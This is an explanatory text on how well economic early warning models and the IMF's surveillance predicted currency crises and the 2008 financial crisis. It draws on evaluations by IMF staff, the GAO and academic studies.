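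The Sachs, Tornell and Velasco model predicts how severely a crisis will affect each country but not when it will happen, so it has no hits or false alarms to count. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.11 with the actual falls in their currencies in 1997, and the best of several variants reached 0.23. The model ranked Argentina as the second most vulnerable of 23 countries, but Argentina was the least affected by that measure. Even when Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on the events of 1997, it fitted them somewhat worse than the signals approach had forecast them.

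Tornell published a revised version of the model in 1998. Using coefficients from the Mexican episode alone, it predicted the pattern of 1997 about as well as the signals approach did, but only because of a series of small changes he had made after the Asian crisis. When Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder tried the revised version on the crises of 1998, it did poorly. Berg and Pattillo were confident that future papers would predict past crises, but re-estimating a model on old data is not enough for a fair test if its designer already knows the outcome.

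They concluded that currency crises are predictable, "but not very well". In a slightly harsher summary, the IMF (1999) concluded that the forecasts contained some information but that the models did not yet improve much on informed guesses. These weak results led Osband and Van Rijckeghem to look for safe currencies instead of endangered ones.

### Better models, with hindsight

Edison tested the signals approach again in 2000, with more countries and a few more indicators, and her results were mixed too. The Asian economies had shown signs of vulnerability for months before July 1997, and the model anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well. But it frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She concluded that such a system is a useful diagnostic tool but cannot replace the work of economists who follow each country.

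Edison preferred to speak of finding countries that need closer scrutiny, while Berg and Pattillo spoke of predicting crises. Edison called the distinction "essentially a matter of semantics", but it matters when someone has to grade the model. If no crisis comes, a forecast of one was wrong, but advice to look more closely at Brazil is hard to prove wrong, especially if the closer look turns up a real weakness.

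The IMF's five-variable DCSD model seemed to do better on Asia. Berg and Pattillo reported in 2000 that it produced fairly high warnings for Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea, and a low one for the Philippines. But the model included the ratio of short-term debt to reserves, which a forecaster in 1996 would probably not have used. Thailand's estimated risk was relatively high even without that ratio, and it rose steadily until the devaluation. The main danger signs there were a large current account deficit and falling reserves. In South Korea and Indonesia, however, the debt ratio was the key variable, so those warnings depended more on hindsight.

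Berg and Pattillo summarized the record of four models that mostly predated the Asian crisis. The best model caught half of the crises in the data used to build it and a third of the crises outside that data. More than half of each model's alarms were false.

### Live forecasts from 1999

In 1999 IMF staff began tracking the forecasts of four models in real time, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. Berg and colleagues published the results in 2004. Two of the models, the signals approach and the DCSD model, had a 24-month horizon. The other two came from private financial firms and had much shorter horizons.

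One of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' scores for the risk of a currency crisis. The results for the other were inconclusive. The two private models generally performed poorly. Berg and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the journal version, published in 2005.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on the two long-horizon models in *International Financial Crises* (2003). The IMF counted an alarm when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 23 percent in the DCSD model or 15 percent in the signals approach. About 80 percent of the alarms were false. When there was no alarm, a crisis still followed about 9 percent of the time. The models anticipated Turkey's 2001 crisis reasonably well but failed to anticipate Argentina's.

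By these figures, 80 percent of alarms were false, compared with 63 percent in the Asian test. But a crisis was about 2.2 times as likely after an alarm as without one (20 percent against 9), compared with only 1.5 times as likely in the Asian test (37 percent against 24). The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common crises are. In the Asian test, 27 percent of months preceded a crisis and the noise-to-signal ratio at the lower cut-off was 0.61. If the same model, with the same ratio, had run in a quieter period when only 10 percent of months preceded a crisis, 84 percent of its alarms would have been false.

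The quiet period also left few crises to test the models on. The GAO lists 14 major crises in emerging markets from 1990 to 2001, and only three of them (Ecuador, Turkey and Argentina) date from 1999 or later. The models' definition of a currency crisis also includes milder episodes, but three is a tiny sample of the disasters governments most want to avoid. A model that raised alarms at random a third of the time would have about a one in four chance of catching at least two of the three.

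Long horizons make the problem worse. Nobody could grade a 24-month forecast made in 1999 until 2001, and by early 2004 only two non-overlapping 24-month periods had passed. The unclear evidence on one of the models is therefore not surprising. The good result for the other is encouraging, but one more crisis in a country it had not flagged might have changed that result.

### Compared with what?

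The alternatives did not do well either. The GAO also examined growth forecasts from the IMF's twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook*, which was its main tool for forecasting country risks until 1999. The forecasts predicted 15 of the 134 recessions that occurred in emerging markets between 1991 and 2001. For the 14 major crises, they predicted average growth of 4.4 percent, but output fell by an average of 5.7 percent.

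The IMF's forecasts tended to extend the existing trend. They were much more likely to predict a recession if the country had been in one the year before, but nearly all the recessions that came with crises followed a year of growth. For the current account, which the IMF considers important in explaining crises, assuming no change from the year before would have been more accurate than the IMF's forecasts for more than three quarters of the countries. Private forecasters were about equally bad at predicting recessions.

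The IMF objected that the GAO gave the growth forecasts and the models more weight than they had in practice. Since May 2001 they had been only two of the six inputs to the Vulnerability Exercise. The others were estimates of each country's need for foreign money, market prices, reviews of its banks and financial markets, and the judgment of the economists assigned to it. The GAO replied that it had focused on the only two that were mature and quantifiable. It could not get data on how the other four had performed, because the IMF treated them as part of its staff's internal deliberations. So the IMF may well have been right that its economists' judgment helped, but outsiders could not check.

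In February 1997, Moody's gave Thailand a negative outlook, the first sign of trouble in its ratings of the countries that the Asian crisis hit. Ilan Goldfajn and Rodrigo Valdés found in 1998 that currency traders' expectations do not help predict crises. Berg and Pattillo tested the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates, which should widen when investors fear a devaluation, and found that it predicted crises much less well than the signals approach.

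However, beating credit ratings is a fairly easy test for a currency model, because a rating assesses whether a borrower will repay, and a government can devalue its currency and still pay its debts. The comparison with analysts who scored the risk of a currency crisis directly is fairer and reflects better on the models.

### A dispute over what counts as success

At a public IMF forum in Washington on 1 November 2001, Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank presented the bank's Alarm Clock model, which estimated the risk that a currency would fall sharply within the next month. The model covered 19 emerging markets and had been making live forecasts since January 2000. Over about 20 months, it gave 48 alarms for falls of 10 percent or more. Only six such falls happened, so at least 42 of the alarms were false.

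Garber nevertheless considered this performance reasonably good, because he judged the model by how much money an investor would have made by following it. In past data, the most profitable rule for falls of 10 percent or more was to leave a currency once the estimated risk of such a fall passed about 2.1 percent. If the estimates are accurate, an alarm at that level will be false about 98 times out of 100. A false alarm usually costs the investor only a month of relatively high interest, while a missed collapse can cost a quarter of the investment. An investor who bets against the currency can also profit from a fall too small to count as an event. According to Garber, trading on the live forecasts would have earned about as much as the rule did in past data. There were only six large falls, however, so a few lucky trades could account for much of the profit.

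Kristin Forbes, an MIT economist then working at the US Treasury, asked whether a government could learn anything from such models. She compared the Alarm Clock with models from Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston on the 16 countries that all three covered, from January to October 2001. The three models did not all rank the same country as most vulnerable in any month.

She then tried an easier test, checking whether any country ranked among the four most vulnerable in all three models. This happened four times: Poland in February and March, Turkey in April and Argentina in July. If each model had picked its four countries at random, it would have happened two or three times. No country ranked among the four safest in all three. In May, every pair of models was negatively correlated, so the countries one model rated as riskier tended to get safer ratings from the other two.

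All three models, however, showed lower average vulnerability in October 2001 than in August, even though the attacks of 11 September had darkened the outlook for the world economy and many emerging markets now had to pay more to borrow. Forbes explained that many currencies had lost value in the meantime, which made a further fall less likely. The models were working as designed, but she doubted that governments should care. A large devaluation often brings a wider crisis when a country is defending a peg, but a 5 percent fall in a floating currency can be a healthy adjustment that helps exporters. She wanted models of problems that still did serious damage, such as a country's inability to borrow abroad or weaknesses in its financial system.

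Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's work on early warning, thought Forbes's test was tough. He expected the models to agree more over a longer period. He conceded that false alarms were common, especially in calm years, but asked what would do better. The models had clearly outperformed interest rates and credit ratings. In some periods, particularly the Asian crisis, they had done much better than the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that scores the risk of currency crises.

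A fixed procedure avoids preconceptions. Borensztein's example was that people who regard South Korea as a success story tend to explain away bad figures. He said nobody should put the IMF on automatic pilot, and he saw the models as a first step to show which countries deserved a closer look.

Carmen Reinhart, who chaired the forum, was less troubled by the disagreement between models, since their builders had different aims and an investor needs less notice than a government. That explains why a bank's model and the IMF's might disagree, but not why three banks' models did, despite similar horizons and largely the same data. The banks may have disagreed partly because they made different choices about details that a few dozen past crises could not settle. Garber gave an example from his own model, which included variables for contagion, the spread of a crisis from one country to another.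 He distrusted these variables because, although they improved the fit to past data, he thought they had no value for forecasting. Russia's crisis in 1998 had spread widely, but Brazil's a few months later hardly spread at all, although it was widely expected to spread across Latin America.

### Why interest faded

Work on the models was still active in March 2002, when the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2002) devoted a chapter to them, subtitled "The Next Steps Forward". Interest then faded as the crises in Turkey and Argentina passed and few new ones followed.

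Part of the reason is probably the high share of false alarms in calm years. Economists who check a dozen countries and find nothing will pay less attention to the next one. Researchers also had few new crises to test improvements on. Meanwhile, more countries had let their currencies float, so the event the models predicted mattered less, as Forbes had pointed out.

The IMF also had a practical reason to care about currency crises in particular. When foreign money suddenly stops flowing into a country, its government may ask the IMF for a loan, and a warning helps the IMF plan for such requests (IMF 2009). With fewer countries in trouble, that reason became less pressing. The models became only one part of the Vulnerability Exercise.

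Private banks had even less reason to rely on the models. Garber told the forum that Deutsche Bank's risk managers used the Alarm Clock's probabilities as one "straw in the wind", alongside what they knew about clients' trades and which companies were short of cash. He said large trades are prompted by "a very convincing story and not by a machine".

The 2002 report also had a chapter on credit derivatives and collateralized debt obligations, which let banks pass the risk of their loans to other investors. The IMF's early warning models had no variable for these instruments, and the IMF did not run the models on the United States or the United Kingdom, the main centres of that market.

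## What did the IMF say before 2008, and why did it give no clear warning?

The IMF gave no clear warning of the 2008 crisis, although people inside it had described much of what was about to go wrong. From 2004 to mid-2007, its main message was that the world economy was healthy and the large banks were sound. The fullest account of this failure is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work independently of its management.

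The evaluators read internal and public documents and interviewed IMF staff, managers, officials in member countries and members of the Executive Board, which represents those countries. They set aside any account that differed from the others unless they found further evidence for it. They regarded crises as inherently unpredictable, so they did not fault the IMF for failing to predict this one. They asked whether it had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile and told member countries about them. They admitted to using hindsight, since they knew which weaknesses to look for. Hindsight makes missed signs easy to find, but it doesn't show how many equally alarming signs came to nothing.

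### Public optimism and scattered warnings

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* is mainly about growth, while its *Global Financial Stability Report* covers banks and markets. IMF staff also visit each member country regularly and write a report on its policies. The IMF calls all of this surveillance. For each year, the table shows one reassuring message from the IMF beside a warning that the evaluators found elsewhere in its reports, meetings and internal papers.

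| Year | Reassuring message | Warning elsewhere in the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The world outlook is "among the rosiest" in a decade | Stability report: the longer an asset bubble lasts, the more disruptive its end may be |
| 2005 | The US financial sector is resilient and well regulated | A Board member: this is "the calm before the storm" |
| 2006 | A weaker US housing market will probably have little effect on the financial sector | Internal experts: losses on mortgages could spread from one institution to another |
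| 2007 | World growth will stay strong, and risks have fallen since September | Stability report: investors' positions in some markets could unwind in a disorderly way |

By April 2006, IMF staff had noticed that unusual mortgages, such as loans on which the borrower at first pays only interest, made up a growing share of American lending. They still offered reassurance, reasoning that few mortgage borrowers had defaulted in the past and that banks had passed on much of the risk through securitization, which means bundling loans into securities and selling them to investors. But a team of the IMF's own financial experts pointed out the same year that the new kinds of loan had little history of defaults, and that nobody really knew where the risk had ended up. American house prices peaked in the summer of 2006.

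Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, had given a more detailed warning in August 2005, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that people managing other people's money had growing incentives to take risks, especially when interest rates were low, and that this could drive asset prices away from their underlying value. Credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default, were multiplying. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full-blown shortage of cash could follow. Lending between banks began to dry up in August 2007.

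The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere. According to the Independent Evaluation Office, his argument changed neither the IMF's work programme nor the reports that followed. Most staff saw financial markets as inherently stable and considered the danger improbable. Rajan had also called the downturn improbable, but he argued that it would do enough damage to be worth preparing for anyway. Some staff told the evaluators that others in the IMF had objected to Rajan taking the lead on finance.

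Most of the other warnings gave governments little to act on. In a background paper for the evaluation, Wagner (2010) found that staff rarely stated how likely a danger was, how severe it could be or when it might come. Officials in member countries complained to the evaluators about a "laundry list" of risks in no order of importance. Many admitted that they read only the summaries of the two big reports, and those summaries were optimistic.

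The IMF did warn loudly about one problem, which was that the United States was spending far more abroad than it earned and borrowing the difference from Asian countries and oil exporters. The IMF feared that foreign investors would suddenly sell their American assets, sinking the dollar and pushing up interest rates. In 2008 investors instead bought dollars for safety, and world interest rates fell to new lows. The IMF had correctly identified a large imbalance, but it did not examine how the money flowing into the United States was feeding the housing boom and risk-taking by banks.

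The evaluators found that the IMF's confidential briefings largely matched its public message, which suggests that it was not hiding greater fears to avoid frightening the markets. Between 2004 and 2008, staff brought up oil prices and inflation with the Board far more often than credit derivatives or leverage (investing with borrowed money). In July 2007, when the American market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) was already collapsing, staff raised their growth forecast.

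The IMF's tone became more cautious in October 2007. In April 2008, its stability report estimated that the financial sector could lose up to $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist. By that summer, before Lehman Brothers failed in September, the IMF's management was again saying publicly that the worst news was over.

### The countries left out

The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise, like its work on early warning models, covered only emerging markets, not rich countries. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme (a loan with policy conditions) as medium or high vulnerability. The evaluators counted this as a success.

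That result counts only the correct warnings. An exercise that rated every country "medium or high" would have passed the same test. To judge the ratings, we would also need to know what share of the countries with those ratings never needed help. One strength of the test is that the ratings used data from a year before the crisis reached most emerging markets, so staff could not adjust them to the outcome.

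Some senior staff and Board members had suggested including rich countries in the exercise in 2003 and 2004. The evaluators never established why the IMF decided against it, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell a rich country's government that the country was on the list. A lack of precedents cannot have been the reason, because Norway had a banking crisis in 1988 and Finland and Sweden had theirs in 1991. Kaminsky and her co-authors had included all three countries in the data for the original signals approach.

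Adding the United States to the existing models might not have been enough. The IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa explain in *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (2009) that the models built after the 1990s looked for sudden stops in foreign money flowing in, whereas crises in rich countries are more likely to start in the financial sector. Such a model could have flagged the American trade deficit and so repeated the warning about the dollar that the IMF was already giving. In 2009 IMF staff designed a version for rich countries and found that it would have identified the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland from 2006 data, but they designed it knowing what had happened.

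The IMF also lacked another source of information about the United States. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank had begun the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which specialists examine a country's banks, markets and regulators in depth. Participation was voluntary, and the United States declined each of the IMF's repeated requests between 2004 and 2007.

The Independent Evaluation Office regrets the refusal but doubts that an assessment would have raised the alarm. The British case supports that doubt. When IMF specialists updated their assessment of the United Kingdom in February 2006, they noted more subprime lending, worsening loan quality and growing reliance on wholesale funding (money borrowed from institutions and investors rather than depositors). They still concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in rich countries. In 2007, Northern Rock, a British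 mortgage lender, needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

Stress tests were one reason for such verdicts. In a stress test, the examiner assumes a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates whether each bank could absorb its losses. The IMF's teams often chose shocks that were too mild, partly because governments were sensitive about severe ones. Their calculations also typically stopped at the first round of losses. In a real crisis, a bank that has lost money may sell assets, which lowers the value of what other banks hold, or stop lending to those banks. Either response can cause a banking system that passed the test to fail.

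The IMF even recommended the American and British approach to other countries. Its staff told Germany and Canada that their banks earned too little and should innovate more. A senior IMF official later told the evaluators that the high profits of American and British banks had been one of the key warning signs the IMF missed. So staff were watching a useful indicator, but they took high profits as a sign of efficiency instead of risk.

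### Iceland

Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100 percent of annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. At that size, a loss of a tenth of the banks' assets would equal a year's output, so the government could not credibly promise to rescue them. IMF staff mentioned the banks' size in their 2007 report on Iceland but did not treat it as an urgent weakness. They worried mainly about the economy overheating. They called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and judged the banks well placed to withstand large shocks.

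The Independent Evaluation Office recounts that one member of the Executive Board objected that Iceland was essentially working like a hedge fund, because it borrowed abroad to buy foreign assets. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that often use borrowed money. Several investment banks had also raised serious doubts. The IMF then went about six months without a mission chief for Iceland, the person who leads the team responsible for the country. Earlier in 2007, an IMF task force on improving financial surveillance had praised the work on Iceland as a useful example for other teams.

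In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland that were hard to reconcile. The update to its financial-sector assessment found the banks resilient in stress tests and counted their growing retail deposits as a way of spreading risk. Many of those deposits came from savers abroad through the online bank Icesave, and the update noted only in passing that these savers might withdraw their money quickly. The regular country report took a broader view of the economy and warned that a long shortage of foreign cash could severely strain it. All three of Iceland's large banks collapsed in October.

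An early warning model with no variable for the size of the banks could easily have missed this crisis. But nobody needed a model to see that a figure in the IMF's own reports had increased tenfold.

### Why the warnings had no effect

Comparing countries helps to narrow down the causes. Wagner found that the IMF clearly warned emerging markets about credit booms, overheating and unsustainable debts, but usually did not warn rich countries with similar weaknesses in the same way. In early 2007, staff were worried enough about Latvia to form a special working group and prepare contingency plans. The same unit of the IMF's European Department covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, two rich countries with property booms. Staff pointed out the danger to banks from Ireland's overheated property market, but discussed a fall in UK property prices mainly as a threat to consumer spending.

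The same unit treated the two countries differently, which a general lack of skill or data can hardly explain. The evaluators blame a belief that serious crises did not happen in countries with sophisticated markets, and deference to the officials who ran them. American and British central banks employed many excellent economists and could see confidential information about individual banks, so IMF staff felt awkward about contradicting them. The evaluators call this "intellectual capture". But staff did tell the Swiss authorities that the country's two largest banks had borrowed too heavily and were too exposed abroad, and the authorities appreciated the advice.

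The evaluators also blame groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to debate without questioning its shared assumptions. Most IMF economists had similar training and believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble. They focused on evidence about the dollar, the danger they already expected, and neglected evidence about other dangers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from interviews held after the crisis, when everyone knew which beliefs had been wrong. The evaluators also set aside minority accounts unless they found further support for them, which is slightly awkward in a study of groupthink.

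Career incentives also discouraged dissent. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional judgment that proved wrong. Some large rich countries openly pressed the IMF to soften its reports, and one staff member described the final meetings with a government as negotiations over wording. Staff and managers reported no such pressure from the United States. Many staff members still censored themselves, because they believed that they could criticize the largest shareholders only so far and that management would side with the government in a dispute.

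Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Rajan, several Board members and some internal reviewers did speak up, but nobody had the job of following up on what they said. One department produced the stability report and others dealt with individual countries. In a survey, almost half of the respondents from the country departments said they seldom or never used the stability report, mostly because they found nothing in it about their own country. Departments reviewed each other's drafts so late that the comments rarely changed much. The IMF's leadership also changed repeatedly, with three managing directors and one acting director during the period.

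Economists also lacked good tools for connecting finance to the rest of the economy. The IMF's standard policy models treated money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way. Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2008, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought banks and lending were relatively unimportant for economic fluctuations. Staff sometimes compared what households or companies owned with what they owed, but the results could mislead during a boom. A family that owes 300,000 dollars on a house priced at 500,000 seems to have a cushion of 200,000, but a 40 percent fall in the price would wipe it out.

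### Was the information missing?

The Independent Evaluation Office concluded that a lack of data was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. The IMF had ignored or misread much of the data it had, such as figures on credit growth and household debt. Its April 2008 estimate of $1 trillion in losses required no additional access to data. It had warned emerging markets on the basis of much poorer statistics, and it had praised securitization for spreading risk despite a shortage of data.

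IMF staff disputed this in their formal response in January 2011, and many Board members shared their concern. Staff wrote that they had lacked data on individual banks, commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets, and links between institutions. Supervisors had been reluctant to share this information. With better data, staff might have been able to tell whether securitization was spreading risk or concentrating it.

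The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Iceland's bank assets and America's housing boom were visible, which was enough to justify a warning that these economies were vulnerable. Explaining how losses on a fairly small class of mortgages could bring down banks around the world required knowing who held the securities and who had lent to the holders. Ghosh and colleagues write that many commentators noticed the rise in house prices, but few understood how lightly regulated and heavily indebted institutions outside ordinary banking could turn a modest mortgage problem into a world crisis. Still, if nobody knew where the risk was, the IMF had no basis for calling the system safe.

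The managing director broadly accepted the evaluation and called the failure to warn a "humbling fact". Staff agreed with the main conclusion and most of the recommendations, but they thought "groupthink" described the failure as much as it explained it. They argued that they had probably considered the contrary views but misjudged them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They also disputed that a more varied workforce would have seen the crisis coming. Most financial experts of every background had missed it too, and the people the evaluators credited with foresight were mainly economists with doctorates from American and British universities. Staff agreed that the IMF should hire more widely, but for other reasons.

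The evaluators wanted the IMF to emphasize risks in large economies more often, even if some never materialized. Staff replied that this would mean more false alarms, and that officials might respond by reciting a standard list of dangers in every report. Setting a model's warning threshold involves the same trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. An unnecessary warning does little harm compared with the damage of 2008, but the concern about standard lists has some force, because part of the IMF's problem before 2008 was that it mentioned so many risks without ranking them.

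### The Early Warning Exercise

In late 2008 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF to develop a new early warning exercise with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, described the exercise's aims in a blog post, *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Lipsky, 2010). Staff would look for tail risks, unlikely events that would do great harm, without trying to predict when they might happen. Each warning was to include a plausible scenario, the consequences of doing nothing and specific policy advice.

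*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014), a paper written for the evaluation office, describes how the Early Warning Exercise works. Twice a year, staff choose a few topics using models, conversations with investors and academics, and their own judgment, so the exercise is not an early warning system in the sense of a fixed procedure. The IMF then presents the broader economic dangers, and the Financial Stability Board presents those involving banks and regulation, to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors. Each committee member may bring at most two people, though about 80 people attend. Nobody takes formal minutes, and the IMF publishes no report of the discussion.

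The secrecy is meant to let ministers speak freely, and Robinson found that they were keen to attend. But the secrecy also limits what the exercise can achieve. Many senior officials knew little about the contents, even when their own minister had been in the room, and many senior people at the IMF had not heard the conclusions either. Very few of those he interviewed could name an effect on policy, though one central bank governor had asked his staff to look into a risk and one finance minister had used an idea in a speech.

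The two organizations also worked together less closely over time. At first they agreed on a joint list of the main risks, but they dropped it in 2012 because it took a lot of work and often had little to do with the final presentations. Robinson found that their presentations after that were consistent but not integrated. This is a serious weakness in an exercise that the G20 requested because nobody had connected what economists knew with what bank supervisors knew.

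The Vulnerability Exercise also changed, but it stayed much closer to the early warning systems of the 1990s. By 2014 it covered 33 rich countries, 49 emerging markets and 74 low-income countries. For emerging markets, it compared 28 economic and financial variables with thresholds based on past crises. Staff set each threshold to minimize the percentage of missed crises plus the percentage of false alarms. If the false alarm percentage is a share of calm periods, as is usual, this maximizes the Youden index. In slides on the IMF's approach, Canetti (2013) wrote that the threshold method had a "poor history of predicting actual crises".

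The economists responsible for a country see the model's result and decide the final rating. This could be risky, because an evaluation had found them too close to the governments they monitored. In the summer of 2013, their ratings matched the model's for two thirds of 145 countries, and they were as likely to raise the rating as to lower it for the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out leniency towards a few powerful members. Management receives the ratings, and staff may share a country's rating with its own government, but the Board and the public do not see the ratings of individual countries.

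The cultural change the evaluators had asked for came more slowly. Robinson reports that senior staff thought people had become readier to disagree. In a 2013 survey, 58 percent of staff in the most senior grades surveyed said the IMF let employees challenge traditional ways of doing things. Fewer than 20 percent of the more junior economists and other professionals, who do most of the analysis, said the same.

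The evaluation office studied the subject again, covering the years 2013 to 2017. Zettelmeyer (2018), in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, judged the IMF's part of the Early Warning Exercise to be of high quality and found that it often raised risks long before they appeared in the public reports. But the two organizations had still not integrated their presentations, and the warnings still did not reach policymakers who did not attend. The IMF reviewed its handling of risk again in its *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021).

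The public stability report did less well. Zettelmeyer identified six episodes in those years that shook the markets and could have become much worse, including Greece's near-exit from the euro and the turmoil in China's stock market in 2015. Staff had discussed only one of the six in any depth beforehand. He was most critical of their failure to consider a fall in commodity prices, a classic trigger of crises in emerging markets. They often began to warn about a danger just after it appeared. He considers this defensible, since an event can reveal that a risk was greater than anyone thought, but it means the first warning comes too late.

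One of the six episodes began in May 2013, when the Federal Reserve hinted that it might soon buy fewer bonds and investors pulled large sums out of emerging markets. Staff had raised the risk of such a reaction in the confidential Early Warning Exercise that April, but had not listed it among the main risks in the stability report published the same month. A public warning might have given governments a few weeks to prepare, or it might have prompted investors to leave sooner. The April warning is a single success, and because the presentations are secret, outsiders cannot count how many of the other warnings were false alarms.

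## Did the older indicators identify the countries hit hardest in 2008?

Economists disagree about whether the older indicators identified the countries hit hardest in 2008. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, who had built one of the first early warning regressions together, later disagreed on this question. Rose and Mark Spiegel, of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, found almost no link between a country's condition in 2006 and the damage it suffered. Frankel and George Saravelos found that countries with larger reserves in 2007 fared better.

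Both teams set themselves an easier task than a real early warning system faces. They knew that a crisis had occurred, and it had struck most of the world within a few months, so they only had to explain why some countries suffered more than others, without predicting when the crisis would strike.

### Severity as a hidden variable

*Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) compared 107 countries, leaving out very poor ones and small middle-income ones. No single statistic measures how badly a country suffered. Latvia's output, for example, fell by 4.6 percent in 2008, while its currency barely moved. The paper therefore treated severity as a hidden variable measured, with some error, by four outcomes: output growth, the stock market, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating.

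The model has two parts. For a country i, a possible cause x and an outcome j,

severityᵢ = g·xᵢ + error

outcomeᵢⱼ = bⱼ·severityᵢ + error

Rose and Spiegel estimate g and the b's together, setting b to 1 for the stock market to fix the scale. Suppose b is 0.2 for the credit rating and some cause has a g of −3. One more unit of that cause then lowers the predicted change in the stock market by 3 points and in the credit rating by 0.6. In this model, every cause must affect the four outcomes in the same proportions. This makes sense if a single underlying crisis drives all four, but an indicator that predicts only falls in the currency will fit poorly.

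Rose and Spiegel also ranked countries with a simpler statistical summary of the four outcomes. Iceland comes first by a wide margin, followed by Ukraine and Estonia. Some other positions look odd. Argentina comes fourth, although its output grew by 6 percent. Japan seems to have been hit only lightly, mainly because the yen rose. The United States, where the crisis began, is only 27th. Its output still grew slightly in 2008, and the dollar rose a little.

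They then added more than sixty possible causes to the model one at a time, all measured in 2006 or earlier, and always controlled for population and income. The causes included bank regulation, credit, house prices, foreign debt, reserves, government budgets and the quality of institutions. Richer countries tended to suffer more. The only other robust predictor of severity was how much the value of a country's stock market had grown relative to its output between 2003 and 2006.

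If sixty possible causes are tested, about three should pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. The stock market estimate is more than five times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But the fall in the stock market is also one of the four outcomes, and a market that has risen a lot has further to fall. Frankel and Saravelos tested the five-year rise in share prices against five separate measures of damage, and it predicted none of them.

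Other indicators worked in some versions of the model and not in others. Countries with large current account deficits suffered more in four of the five versions, but the effect disappeared once Rose and Spiegel allowed for differences between regions. The same happened for countries whose banks had lent a lot relative to their deposits. Eastern European countries suffered badly, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one weakness from whatever else they had in common.

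The most surprising result is that Rose and Spiegel found no reliable effect of house prices, but this estimate is also one of the least precise. It is −2.96 with a standard error of 5.37, which is compatible with a large harmful effect as well as with none. When they left the exchange rate out of the four outcomes, the estimate became −11.4 with a standard error of 5.8, almost exactly at the border of statistical significance.

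### Three explanations for the failure

Rose and Spiegel considered three reasons why so few of the causes they tested helped identify the countries hit hardest. Each country might have had its own causes, but they doubted this because the crises came at nearly the same time. A single global shock might have struck every country at once. Or the shock might have begun in one country, probably the United States, and spread through links that their model left out.

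They argued that all three possibilities are bad news for early warning systems. If causes differ from country to country, no common model will identify them. If the shock was global or spread from abroad, a country's ability to withstand it seemed unrelated to anything they had measured.

This is a fair reading of their results, but the results depend on what they measured. For instance, they included domestic bank credit relative to output, but not banks' total assets. Iceland's oversized banks had grown largely by borrowing and investing abroad, so much of the danger didn't show up in domestic credit.

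In a companion paper, Rose and Spiegel tested whether the crisis had spread through direct links with the United States. Countries with heavy exposure to American assets or trade fared about the same as others, and if anything slightly better. This counts against direct spread through those links, but lenders could still have pulled back from risky borrowers everywhere, including in countries with few American ties.

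Rose and Spiegel (2011) extended their data to 2009 in *Cross-country causes and consequences of the crisis*. They again found few reliable indicators, though richer countries and those with looser credit-market regulation seemed to suffer more. In their first study, they had found no clear effect of credit-market regulation.

### Reserves in 2007

To avoid choosing indicators with hindsight, Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, based their choice on earlier research. They reviewed 83 papers and counted how many had found each indicator statistically significant. Reserves were significant in 50 papers, the real exchange rate in 48, output in 25, and credit growth and the current account in 22 each.

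The count favours popular indicators because it doesn't show how often researchers tested one and found nothing. Also, three of the 83 papers were about the 2008 crisis. But reserves and the real exchange rate are so far ahead of the other indicators that neither problem is likely to matter much in choosing these two.

Frankel and Saravelos measured the damage in six ways. They tracked currencies and share prices from 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, to 9 March 2009, when world share prices reached their lowest point. They measured the falls in output and industrial production from mid-2008 to mid-2009, and recorded which countries turned to the IMF for loans. The sixth measure was an index of exchange market pressure.

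Reserves were the most consistent predictor. The researchers measured them in five ways, such as relative to output or short-term debt, and compared each with the first five measures of damage. More than half of these 25 comparisons were statistically significant after allowing for income. The comparisons overlap a good deal, so they are not 25 separate pieces of evidence. But reserves had been the leading candidate before the test began, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the result.

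Past appreciation of the real exchange rate predicted falls in the currency but not in output. The results for credit growth were in the expected direction, but only three of ten were statistically significant. Strong economic growth had been a sign of safety in earlier crises, but in 2008 the countries that had grown fastest suffered larger falls in output. Frankel and Saravelos suggest that this growth had come with credit booms or asset bubbles, and conclude that growth should no longer count as a leading indicator.

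The effect of reserves on currency pressure was consistent but small. Reserves equal to a year's output, far more than most countries hold, were associated with pressure about one standard deviation lower. Across 151 countries, reserves and income together accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in pressure. Adding past appreciation and whether the country had a currency peg raised this to 31 percent, but only 65 countries had the necessary data.

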